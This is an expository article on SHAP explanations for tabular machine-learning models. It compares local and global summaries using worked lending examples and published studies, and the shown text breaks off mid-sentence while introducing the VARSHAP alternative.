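# Local and global SHAP explanations: when explaining a single prediction adds understanding

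## How SHAP explains one prediction and summarises a whole model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It divides a single prediction among the model's inputs, giving each a positive or negative number for its share. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, mainly to explain one prediction at a time. It has since become very common for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a type of information about it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values, which SHAP computes, as the de facto standard for such data.

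Data scientists also average SHAP values over many cases to summarise the whole model. Whether someone who already has this summary learns more from the breakdown of a single case depends partly on what they are trying to do and partly on how the summary is calculated from the individual breakdowns.

### Models, features and predictions

Suppose a lender wants to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. It has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of who repaid. A learning algorithm fits a function to those records. The function is the model, the columns it takes as input are its features, and the number it returns for a new applicant, such as a 40% risk of default, is its prediction. A loan officer could read a model that was just a short table of points, but many models in use are neural networks or sums of hundreds of decision trees, which are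 too complex to understand by reading them.

A local explanation describes why the model gave one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, for example by ranking features or plotting each feature's effect. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make the same distinction in *Explaining by Removing*, and their local example is a single patient's diagnosis. In the notation of *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a global method gives feature $i$ a constant score $e_i$, whereas a local method gives it a score $e_i(\mathbf{x})$ that depends on the input $\mathbf{x}$. In a medical model, age would have one global score for the whole model, or a separate local score for each patient.

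A rejected loan applicant will usually want a local explanation, while an employee who must approve the model before launch will probably start with a global one.

### Dividing up one prediction

SHAP's method of division comes from Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how players who earn a sum together should split it when some contribute more than others and a player's contribution can depend on who else is there. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the idea to machine learning in papers from 2010 and 2014, but it became widely used only after Lundberg and Lee's paper and its accompanying Python software.

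SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the sum they share. You can picture this as learning about an applicant one feature at a time. Before you know any features, your best guess at the model's output is its average prediction, called the base value. Then you learn that the applicant missed a payment, which raises the expected output, and you credit the rise to that feature. You repeat this until you know every feature, when the expected output equals the model's prediction for this applicant.

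The trouble is that the credit can depend on the order. Learning about large debts might matter a lot if you already know that the income is irregular, and much less if you don't. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $F$ is the full set of $d$ features, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$. A coalition $S$ is any set of features that might come before $i$ in the order, including the empty set. The value function $v_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in expected output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features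 before $i$, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders altogether.

In any single order, the steps lead from the base value to the prediction without a gap, so the credits must add up to the distance between them. Averaging over orders preserves the total. Hence

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $\phi_0$ is the base value. A SHAP value is therefore a share of one prediction's distance from the average prediction. It is not a share of the prediction itself, which is an easy mistake to make with a bar labelled "+10".

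Lundberg and Lee call this summing property local accuracy, and they add two others. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its credit does not fall. They proved that among explanations that assign each feature a number and sum them, only the Shapley values have all three properties. This is the main theoretical argument for SHAP over its rivals. But the theorem assumes a value function has already been chosen, so someone still has to decide how to define the model's "expected output" when some inputs are unknown.

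### Filling in the unknown features

Most models need a value for every feature. To compute $v_x(S)$, the software therefore keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $S$ and fills in the rest with values from other cases, which are called the background data. It runs the model on many such fillings and averages the outputs. The documentation of SHAP's explainer for tree models suggests using 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows as background data.

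*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background dataset changes the quantity that the sampling approximates. If the lender uses all past applicants as background, an explanation accounts for the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction for all past applicants. If it uses only approved applicants, the base value will probably be lower, so the explanation accounts for a different gap. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which comparison the SHAP values describe.

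There is then the question of which background values to combine with which known ones. The simpler answer is marginal filling, also called interventional:

$$v_x^{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The symbol $x_S$ means the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ means values for all the other features, drawn from the background data without regard to $x_S$. Conditional filling, also called observational, uses only values that tend to occur alongside the known ones:

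$$v_x^{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If the only known fact is that the applicant is 19, marginal filling will sometimes pair that age with thirty years of continuous employment, because a row in the background data has that work history. Conditional filling would draw from the work histories that 19-year-olds actually have. *RelShap* (2026) and other sources object that marginal filling breaks the dependencies between features and can produce unrealistic cases, for which the model's output may mean very little. Conditional filling is difficult in practice because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. It has to be estimated for each coalition, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, and a poor estimate can introduce its own errors.

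When the features are independent, the two value functions are the same. Otherwise, they lead to different Shapley values (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The model is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, every feature has mean zero, and all three features equal 1 in the case to explain. With independent features, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the coefficients. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.5, marginal filling still gives 1, 2 and 3. Conditional filling (for normally distributed features) gives 1, 2.25 and 2.75, because knowing $x_2$ also gives information about $x_3$, and $x_2$ gets some credit for that.

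Conditional filling can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. The marginal SHAP values for body mass index were zero, but the conditional values were not, because it correlates with features in the model. This looks like an error if the aim is to describe the model, but more sensible if the aim is to find out which measurements carry information about mortality, or to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

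They think the right choice depends on the purpose, and they support each option with an experiment. On loan data, they reset applicants' features to the average one by one, in order of SHAP value. The model's predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. On gene-expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. Resetting a feature that the model doesn't use cannot change its output, so the loan test was bound to favour a method that gives such features no credit. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that marginal values better describe what a particular model computes.

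Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then assumed independent features to make it computable, which in effect turns it into the marginal version. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the choice between the conditional and marginal versions is still unsettled, although recent releases of the common tools default to marginal filling. For tree models, SHAP now uses marginal filling if the user supplies background data, and otherwise uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of each tree. These variants can give different explanations for the same applicant.

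### A worked example

A model with three yes/no features is small enough to explain completely. Let A mean that the applicant missed a payment in the past year, B that their income is irregular, and C that they have large existing debts. Each is "yes" (1) for half of all applicants and "no" (0) for the other half, and they are independent, so marginal and conditional filling agree. The model's prediction, in percentage points of default risk, is

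$$f = 20 + 20A + 40BC.$$

A missed payment always adds 20 points. Irregular income and large debts together add 40 points, but neither adds any alone. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An additive model has no interactions, so its output is a sum of separate functions of single features.

The base value is the average prediction over all applicants. A is "yes" half the time, and B and C are both "yes" a quarter of the time, so the base value is $20 + 10 + 10 = 40$.

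For example, an applicant with a missed payment and an irregular income but no large debts has A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, and the model predicts 40. The three features form eight coalitions. For each coalition, the value function keeps the features in it at the applicant's values and averages the prediction over the others.

| Known features | Expected risk $v_x(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| A | 50 |
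| B | 50 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 30 |
| A, B and C | 40 |

For instance, the entry for A and B is $20 + 20 + 40 \times \tfrac12 = 60$, because C is still unknown and has an even chance of being "yes".

With three features, the weights in the Shapley formula are $\tfrac13$ when no other feature comes first, $\tfrac16$ for each way of having one come first, and $\tfrac13$ when both do. For B, the four changes in expected risk come from adding B to nothing, to A, to C, and to A and C:

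$$\phi_B=\tfrac13(50-40)+\tfrac16(60-50)+\tfrac16(30-30)+\tfrac13(40-40)=5$$

B gets its whole +5 from the orders in which C is still unknown. Once C turns out to be "no", irregular income makes no difference to the prediction. The same steps for C give

$$\phi_C=\tfrac13(30-40)+\tfrac16(40-50)+\tfrac16(30-50)+\tfrac13(40-60)=-15.$$

For A, every bracket equals 10, so $\phi_A = 10$. The three values sum to zero because this applicant's predicted risk equals the base value. An average prediction can still have large SHAP values that cancel out.

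Repeating the calculation for every possible applicant gives the full set.

| A | B | C | Prediction | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B | SHAP value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 | +10 | +15 | +15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | +10 | +5 | −15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | +10 | −15 | +5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | −10 | +15 | +15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | −10 | +5 | −15 |
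| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −10 | −5 | −5 |

A's SHAP value depends only on A. The same is true of any feature that has no interactions, at least with marginal filling. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, which here is $20 \times (1 - 0.5) = 10$. B's SHAP value depends on both B and C, and takes four different sizes.

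The number of possible coalitions doubles with each extra feature, from 8 for three features to more than a million for twenty. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, so its output is an estimate.

The other is the unit of the SHAP values. For a yes/no outcome, many tree models first compute log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and then convert them to a probability. By default, SHAP explains the log-odds. A SHAP value of +1 in log-odds would raise an applicant's probability from 50% to about 73%, but from 90% to only about 96%. Users can ask for values in probability units instead if they use marginal filling.

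### From single cases to displays of the whole model

Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, used these single-case breakdowns to study whole models. They did much to make this practical with an algorithm that computes exact values for tree models, in a time that grows manageably with the size of the model. A data scientist could now explain every row of a dataset, not just a few rows of interest. The result is a large table like the one above, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Each row is a local explanation, and the global displays are all built from the columns.

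The most common one is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. For feature $j$ and $n$ cases, the length of the bar is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j(x^{(k)})\big|,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th case. The formula drops the signs because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel; in the example every feature's plain average is exactly zero. For A, the mean absolute value is 10, since it is 10 in every row. For B it is $(15 + 5 + 15 + 5)/4 = 10$, and C is the same. So the chart for this model has three equal bars, although A and B plainly do not work in the same way.

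The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* describes the same calculation, but if the function receives a single row, it draws that row's SHAP values instead. A local and a global explanation can therefore look almost identical on screen. The global version is popular. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers who had experience with explanation tools, and all ten used this kind of ranking in their work, for example to check that a model's top features were reasonable. Ten people recruited mostly through mailing lists and personal contacts are not a representative sample, but their agreement is striking because the interviews were not specifically about rankings.

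A beeswarm plot keeps the individual values. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, each feature has a horizontal row with one dot per case. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's own value, from low to high. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. By default, the rows are in the same order as in the bar chart. In the example, A's row would have two piles, one at −10 and one at +10, with half of the applicants in each. B's row would have four piles, at −15, −5, +5 and +15, and the two to the right of zero would have the "yes" colour.

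A dependence plot (called a scatter plot in the software) shows a single feature, with each dot's feature value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For A, the dots would fall on just two points, however many applicants there were. For B, the applicants with B = 1 would split between +5 and +15, and those with B = 0 between −15 and −5. According to the documentation for SHAP's *scatter plot*, this vertical spread is a sign of interaction: the same feature value has a different effect on different people's predictions. The user can colour the dots by a second feature to find the other feature responsible. If the dots for B are coloured by C, the two colours separate completely. The documentation's example is a model of income trained on census data from the 1990s, in which 20-year-olds with a lot of education get lower predictions than 20-year-olds with little.

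Lundberg and colleagues also introduced a way to measure such interactions within a single prediction, by splitting each feature's SHAP value into a main effect and an interaction with each other feature. In the example, B's +15 for an applicant with large debts splits into a main effect of +10 and an interaction with C of +5. B's +5 for an applicant without large debts splits into +10 and −5. B's main effect is the same size as A's.

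### Global explanations that do not come from SHAP

SHAP is only one source of global explanations, and for some purposes it is not the obvious one.

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction for each value of a feature. To draw it for B, an analyst sets B to "no" for every case in the dataset, keeps the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions, then repeats this with B set to "yes". In the example, the average rises from 30 to 50. If a feature doesn't interact with others, the dots in its SHAP dependence plot follow the same line, shifted up or down by a constant. If it does, the dots scatter around that line.

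A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the predictions of a complex one. The usual method is to run the complex model on many cases and train a small decision tree on its outputs instead of the real outcomes. The review *Decision trees* describes this as a classic approach that gives the explanation of a black-box model some of a tree's readability. How far the tree can be trusted depends on how often it agrees with the model, and a tree small enough to read will normally differ from the model on some cases.

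Rule sets are lists of if-then statements. An analyst can extract one from a surrogate tree, or the lender can use one as the model itself. Okeson and colleagues use "glass-box" for models that people can inspect directly, such as decision trees, points tables and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The internals of a glass-box model are already an accurate global explanation.

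The three-feature model follows only two rules. The prediction starts at 20% and rises by 20 points for a missed payment. It also rises by 40 points if the applicant has both an irregular income and large debts. A reader can work out the prediction for any applicant from these rules without SHAP values, but not from the three equal bars. For a model made of several hundred trees, a complete set of rules would be far too long to read, so any global explanation short enough to use has to leave something out.

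## What a model-wide summary leaves out

The usual bar chart summarizes a table of SHAP values by dropping the sign of every value, then averaging each feature's column over all cases. Without the signs, readers can't see which way a feature moves predictions. Averaging also hides how much the effect varies from case to case, including very large effects on a few people and differences between groups. A local explanation keeps these details for one case, so it adds information wherever they matter. How much it adds depends on the model and on whether the reader has only the bar chart or a more informative summary.

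### Direction

A bar has the same length whether high values of the feature raise the prediction or lower it. Readers can often guess the direction, as with missed payments, which make default more likely. The guess is less safe for a feature such as the number of accounts a person holds.

It might seem enough to put a plus or minus on each bar, but some features have no single direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model of two independent features that both average zero:

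$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\big(x_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\big)+c\,x_2$$

If $a$ is positive, the first feature raises the output when it is far from zero in either direction and lowers it near zero. If both features follow a standard normal distribution and $a=c=1$, the bars are about 0.97 and 0.80, so the first feature ranks higher. But the straight line that best fits its effect is flat, so neither a plus nor a minus sign would describe it correctly. A local explanation gives the correct sign for each individual case.

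Kim and colleagues propose printing a fitted slope beside each bar, along with a score for how well the slopes together reproduce the model's output. The score matters because a slope near zero can mean either that the feature has little effect or that a straight line describes its effect badly.

### Large effects in a few cases

Suppose that one loan applicant in a hundred has a past bankruptcy, and that this adds 50 points to the predicted risk whatever the other features are. The SHAP value of bankruptcy is +49.5 for those applicants and −0.5 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is 0.99. A global ranking by mean absolute value would put bankruptcy slightly below a feature that moves every prediction up or down by a single point. That ranking is badly misleading for an applicant with a bankruptcy, because it added 50 points to their predicted risk.

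Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in real data in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the preprint of the 2020 paper on tree models. They trained a model on 14,407 people from a US health survey of the early 1970s, using 79 features to predict the risk of death over the following two decades. In the beeswarm plot, many of the medical test results had long tails of high SHAP values, so a test with a short bar could still dominate the prediction for a few people. The rare effects all raised the predicted risk. The researchers take this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long.

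The beeswarm plot is a global display, so an analyst can find such effects without opening anyone's local explanation, as long as the display keeps the individual values. But comparing plots for hundreds of features is slow, which is why people turn to a ranking.

Okeson and colleagues therefore kept the ranking and changed the statistic behind it. They compared mean absolute SHAP with three alternatives:

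- The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values, so one extreme case can make it large.
- The typical range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out extreme cases but keeps effects on a sizeable group.
- The frequency in the top three is the fraction of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest SHAP values, ignoring sign.

The first case study used a model trained on the Adult dataset, which contains 1994 US census data, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean absolute SHAP than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but was in the top three for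 34%. A high mean absolute SHAP can therefore also come from large effects on a minority of people.

The second was a survival model trained on NHANES, the same health survey that Lundberg and colleagues used. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. The red cell count probably ranked high because of outliers, while the white cell count mattered for a larger group of people.

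To see what developers would do with the extra rankings, Okeson and colleagues invited back their ten earlier interviewees, and seven agreed. Four saw the Adult model and three saw the NHANES model. Each first looked at a notebook with the standard bar chart, a beeswarm plot and a dependence plot for every feature, then at a second notebook that added the three other rankings. After each notebook, they said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

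Five of the seven developers looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One of them worked out that outliers had pushed capital gain up the standard ranking. Three developers, including two of those five, looked for features that came high in every ranking and became more confident about them. A developer who followed up on diastolic blood pressure found a group of patients with recorded values below 20, which were almost certainly missing or mistyped data.

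Most of the developers also became less sure of their first description of the model. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". The researchers had hoped for this because they thought the standard chart made people overconfident. Several developers worried about how long it would take to compare four rankings in ordinary work.

The study didn't test whether anyone's understanding became more accurate. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the doubt may have come from being asked the same questions twice. Nobody used local explanations in place of global ones. Perhaps the most interesting result is that people can miss an effect that a global display shows. The first notebook's beeswarm and dependence plots already contained the information behind the new rankings, but most developers described the model using the top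 three to five bars.

A short bar is also weaker evidence for removing a feature from a model than it looks. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a two-feature model whose output clearly depends on the first feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. The data all lie on a ring. Marginal filling combines feature values into points off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's output at those points so that the contributions cancel. The local explanations don't reveal the dependence either, because they all give the feature a value of zero.

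This example is contrived, and the remedy takes little work. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, so that the cases include combinations of values missing from the original data, and then averages the SHAP values of the shuffled cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, after this shuffling, a small average means the feature has little effect on the output.

### Differences between groups

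An average over everyone can also hide an effect that is weak in most of the population but strong in part of it. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) show this in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* with data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. They didn't have access to the tool, so they trained their own model on the scores of 3,373 defendants, using age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender.

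In the partial dependence plots, the average predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. When the researchers separated the defendants by age and criminal record, the differences stayed small for older people with few prior crimes and younger people with many. They were larger for people over 32 with many prior crimes and for people under 32 with few. Someone checking the model for discrimination could wrongly conclude from the overall plots that there was little to investigate.

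Herbinger and colleagues mainly used partial dependence, but they got similar results with SHAP dependence plots. A local explanation could show one defendant in an affected group that ethnicity mattered more to their prediction than the overall plot suggests, but it would not show that the same was true for others in the group. Seeing that requires comparing many local explanations or plotting the group separately.

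### Two models with the same averages

The lending model from the previous section, $f=20+20A+40BC$, shows how much can disappear even without rare cases or unusual groups. Recall that A is a missed payment, B an irregular income and C large debts, and that each is "yes" for half of all applicants, independently. Compare it with an additive model:

$$g = 10 + 20A + 20B + 20C$$

In $g$, each "yes" adds 20 points regardless of the other answers. The average prediction is $10+10+10+10=40$, the same as for $f$. Every feature has a SHAP value of +10 for "yes" and −10 for "no", so the bar chart has three bars of length 10, just as it does for $f$.

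A more detailed summary would give the average SHAP value at each feature value, showing whether that value raises or lowers the prediction, but this doesn't distinguish the models either. In $f$, applicants with an irregular income have a SHAP value for B of +15 if they have large debts and +5 if they don't, which averages to +10. For those with a regular income, the values are −15 and −5, which average to −10. The partial dependence plots are also the same for both models, with each feature moving the average prediction from 30 to 50.

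A reader who has these averages can try to reconstruct a prediction by starting at 40 and adding or subtracting 10 for each feature. This always gives the correct prediction for $g$ but never for $f$.

| A | B | C | Sum of averages | Prediction of $g$ | Prediction of $f$ | Error for $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 10 too low |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 too high |
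| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 too high |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 10 too low |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 10 too low |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 too high |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 too high |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 too low |

Only the spread of the individual SHAP values distinguishes the models. In a beeswarm plot, every feature has two piles of dots for $g$, but B and C each have four for $f$. Ranking the features by range would also show the difference, since B and C have a range of 30 in $f$ and 20 in $g$, while A has 20 in both. The spread also includes a difference between groups, since the mean absolute SHAP value of B in $f$ is 15 among applicants with large debts and 5 among the rest.

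### When the effect plots already contain every local explanation

The sum works for $g$ because $g$ has no interactions, and the same is true of every additive model if SHAP uses marginal filling. The proof is short. Write the model as a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{d}h_j(x_j)$$

Each function depends on only one feature, so with marginal filling the value function of a coalition $S$ splits into known and unknown parts:

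$$v_x(S)=c+\sum_{j\in S}h_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[h_j(X_j)]$$

Adding feature $i$ to the coalition replaces its average term with its actual one. All other terms stay the same, so

$$v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)=h_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[h_i(X_i)].$$

The right-hand side doesn't mention $S$. It makes no difference which features came before $i$, and averaging over all the orders changes nothing:

$$\phi_i(x)=h_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[h_i(X_i)]$$

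Two applicants with the same income therefore have the same SHAP value for income, however different they are otherwise, so the dots in the dependence plot for income lie on a single curve. With one such plot per feature, a reader can look up an applicant's value on each curve and recover the whole local explanation. The curves can have any shape, so the model need not be linear.

For such a model, the local explanation adds no information to the full set of plots. It may still be useful, because looking up twenty values on twenty curves is tedious and the software can do it instantly.

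In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove a more general version of this result. They show that with marginal filling, it holds even when the features depend on each other. They also checked it on a generalised additive model trained on US census data about travel. For the feature they plotted, Kernel SHAP's estimates of the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

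With conditional filling, correlated features can scatter the dots in a dependence plot even when the model has no interactions, because knowing one feature's value changes the expected value of the other. For example, in the linear model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ from Chen and colleagues, suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.5. If the features follow a normal distribution with equal variances, the conditional SHAP value of $x_2$ is $2.75x_2-0.5x_3$. When $x_2$ is 1, this value is 2.25 if $x_3$ is 1 and 3.25 if $x_3$ is −1.

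The unit of the SHAP values also affects how much the effect plots show. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, is additive in log-odds but not in probability. If its SHAP values are in log-odds, the plots contain every local explanation. If they are in percentage points, the effect of a missed payment depends on how high the risk already is, so it can't be read exactly from the plots.

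### What interactions change

Any model can be written as a sum of main effects, one for each feature, plus a term for each pair, each group of three and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{1\dots d}(x)$$

There are many ways to divide a model into such terms, and the value function picks out one of them. Bordt and von Luxburg show that SHAP then shares each term equally among the features in it:

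$$\phi_i=f_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\tfrac13\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots+\tfrac1d f_{1\dots d}$$

In the interacting lending model, each main effect is +10 for "yes" and −10 for "no". The interaction term for B and C is +10 when the two answers are the same and −10 when they differ. SHAP splits this term equally between the two features, so B's +10 for "yes" becomes +15 or +5. The summed averages leave out the interaction term, so they miss every prediction by exactly 10 points.

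A single local explanation includes the interaction term's effect but doesn't show it separately. Take the applicant with all three risk factors, whose SHAP values are +10, +15 and +15. The additive model $20A+30B+30C$ also has a base value of 40, predicts 80 for this applicant, and gives the same three SHAP values. An applicant who sees only their own bars can't tell which of the two models the lender uses. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can even have a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several interactions with different signs.

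A main effect and an interaction can cancel in the same way. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) uses the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. For a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. Its SHAP value is therefore zero, and a reader would naturally conclude that $x_1$ did nothing.

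The same cancellation can shorten a feature's bar, because mean absolute SHAP takes the absolute value only after adding the parts. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part first. For the interacting lending model, A's bar is then 10, and B's and C's are each $10+5=15$. The additive model's three bars stay at 10, so the two models would look different in this version of the chart.

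They also distinguish two things that people usually call global. One is a single number per feature, for example the length of a bar. The other is a complete set of functions for the main effects and all the interactions, which fully describes the model. Every SHAP value follows from those functions by the formula above, so in principle a complete global explanation makes the local one redundant, whether or not the model is additive. A single local explanation isn't enough to recover the functions. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, have since extended this approach to a wide range of explanation methods. They classify the methods by how each one treats the distribution of the features and accounts for interactions.

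Bordt and von Luxburg measured the degree of interaction in four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. It varied widely, even between models trained on the same data, and more interaction did not reliably bring more accuracy. Generalised additive models without interactions were fairly accurate, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. Local explanations may therefore add a lot for one model and almost nothing for another that performs about as well on the same task.

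### Which global explanation is the comparison

Whether a local explanation adds information depends on which global explanation it is compared with. Consider the applicant with a missed payment, an irregular income and no large debts, for whom the SHAP value of B in the interacting model is +5. The bar chart shows only that B's values average 10 in size. An effect plot with one average curve shows the direction but suggests +10, twice the true value. A dependence plot coloured by C gives exactly +5, so the local explanation then only saves the reader some work.

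An analyst can estimate how much the average curves miss for a real model. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that does this and demonstrates it on a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington, DC. Adding up one curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. The same calculation gives 75% for the lending model with interactions and 100% for the additive one.

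Most of the shortfall came from the hour of the day. The network predicted two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days, and the average curve matched neither pattern. After the software drew separate curves for such subsets of the data, the explanation reproduced 90.2% of the variance. Local explanations could still add roughly the remaining 9.8% for a reader who has studied all the plots.

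This is only one model, and the package's developers chose it to demonstrate the package. The percentage is also an average over cases, so an explanation that reproduces 90% of the variance could still be far off for a small group, just as a feature with a short bar can have a large effect on a few people. Gkolemis and colleagues also score each feature by how far its individual effects spread around the average curve, which at least identifies the features whose effects differ most between cases. For hour of the day, the spread was 96 rentals, not much less than the 122 by which the average curve itself varied.

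Interaction plots work best when there are few interactions to show. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, and a single plot coloured by age shows this. But a model with 79 features has 3,081 possible pairs and 79,079 possible groups of three. Software can pick out the strongest interactions, but nobody will study them all. A plot on paper also can't easily show how four or five features act together.

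Unlike a model-wide summary, an explanation of one case can ignore every interaction that doesn't concern that case. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool based on this idea, using curves rather than SHAP values. To explain the predicted bike rentals for one winter weekend, the tool starts with the curve for hour of the day over all the data, then redraws it for weekends only, and then for weekends in winter. The user sees what each added feature changes and can continue to combinations of features that would be impractical to plot for the whole model. The curves are still averages over the cases most similar to the one being explained. The tool includes at least 50 cases at every step, so for an unusual case, some may not be very similar.

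## When SHAP values misdescribe the case they explain

A local explanation can differ from the global one and still misdescribe the case. In the earlier lending model, $f=20+20A+40BC$, the applicant with a missed payment, an irregular income and no large debts has a predicted risk of 40. Irregular income has a SHAP value of +5 for this applicant, although the prediction would still be 40 if the income were regular. The applicant would be mistaken to conclude that a steadier job would have lowered their predicted risk by five points.

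The +5 comes from the half of the orders in which C is still unknown, so it depends on other applicants' debts. If a share $q$ of applicants in the background data have large debts, learning that B is "yes" raises the expected risk by $40q-20q=20q$ points in those orders, and the SHAP value, averaged over all orders, is $10q$. For the same model and the same applicant, the value is therefore 5 when half the applicants in the background data have large debts, 1 when a tenth do, and 9 when nine in ten do.

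### Distant cases in the background

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue in *VARSHAP* that this dependence on the whole population is a basic flaw in a method for explaining single predictions. They demonstrate it with invented data on two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for three groups of patients. In the first version, the outcome is $x_1+0.2x_2$ for everyone. In the second, it changes to $x_1-0.05x_1x_2$ only for group C. They explain the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements are zero. The prediction for this patient and the model's behaviour for similar patients are the same in both versions.

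The SHAP values nevertheless changed. Both were positive in the first version, but in the second the value for $x_1$ rose and the value for $x_2$ became negative. The pattern was similar whether the researchers used trained neural networks or the exact formulas, so training errors did not cause it.

Some change in the SHAP values is expected, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, and new outcomes for group C will usually change the base value. Knowing this is little help to a doctor who wants to understand how the model reaches its prediction for this patient.

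Gajewski and colleagues' alternative, VARSHAP, differs from SHAP in two ways. It fills in unknown features with small random changes around the patient's own values, and it tracks the variance of the model's output instead of the average:

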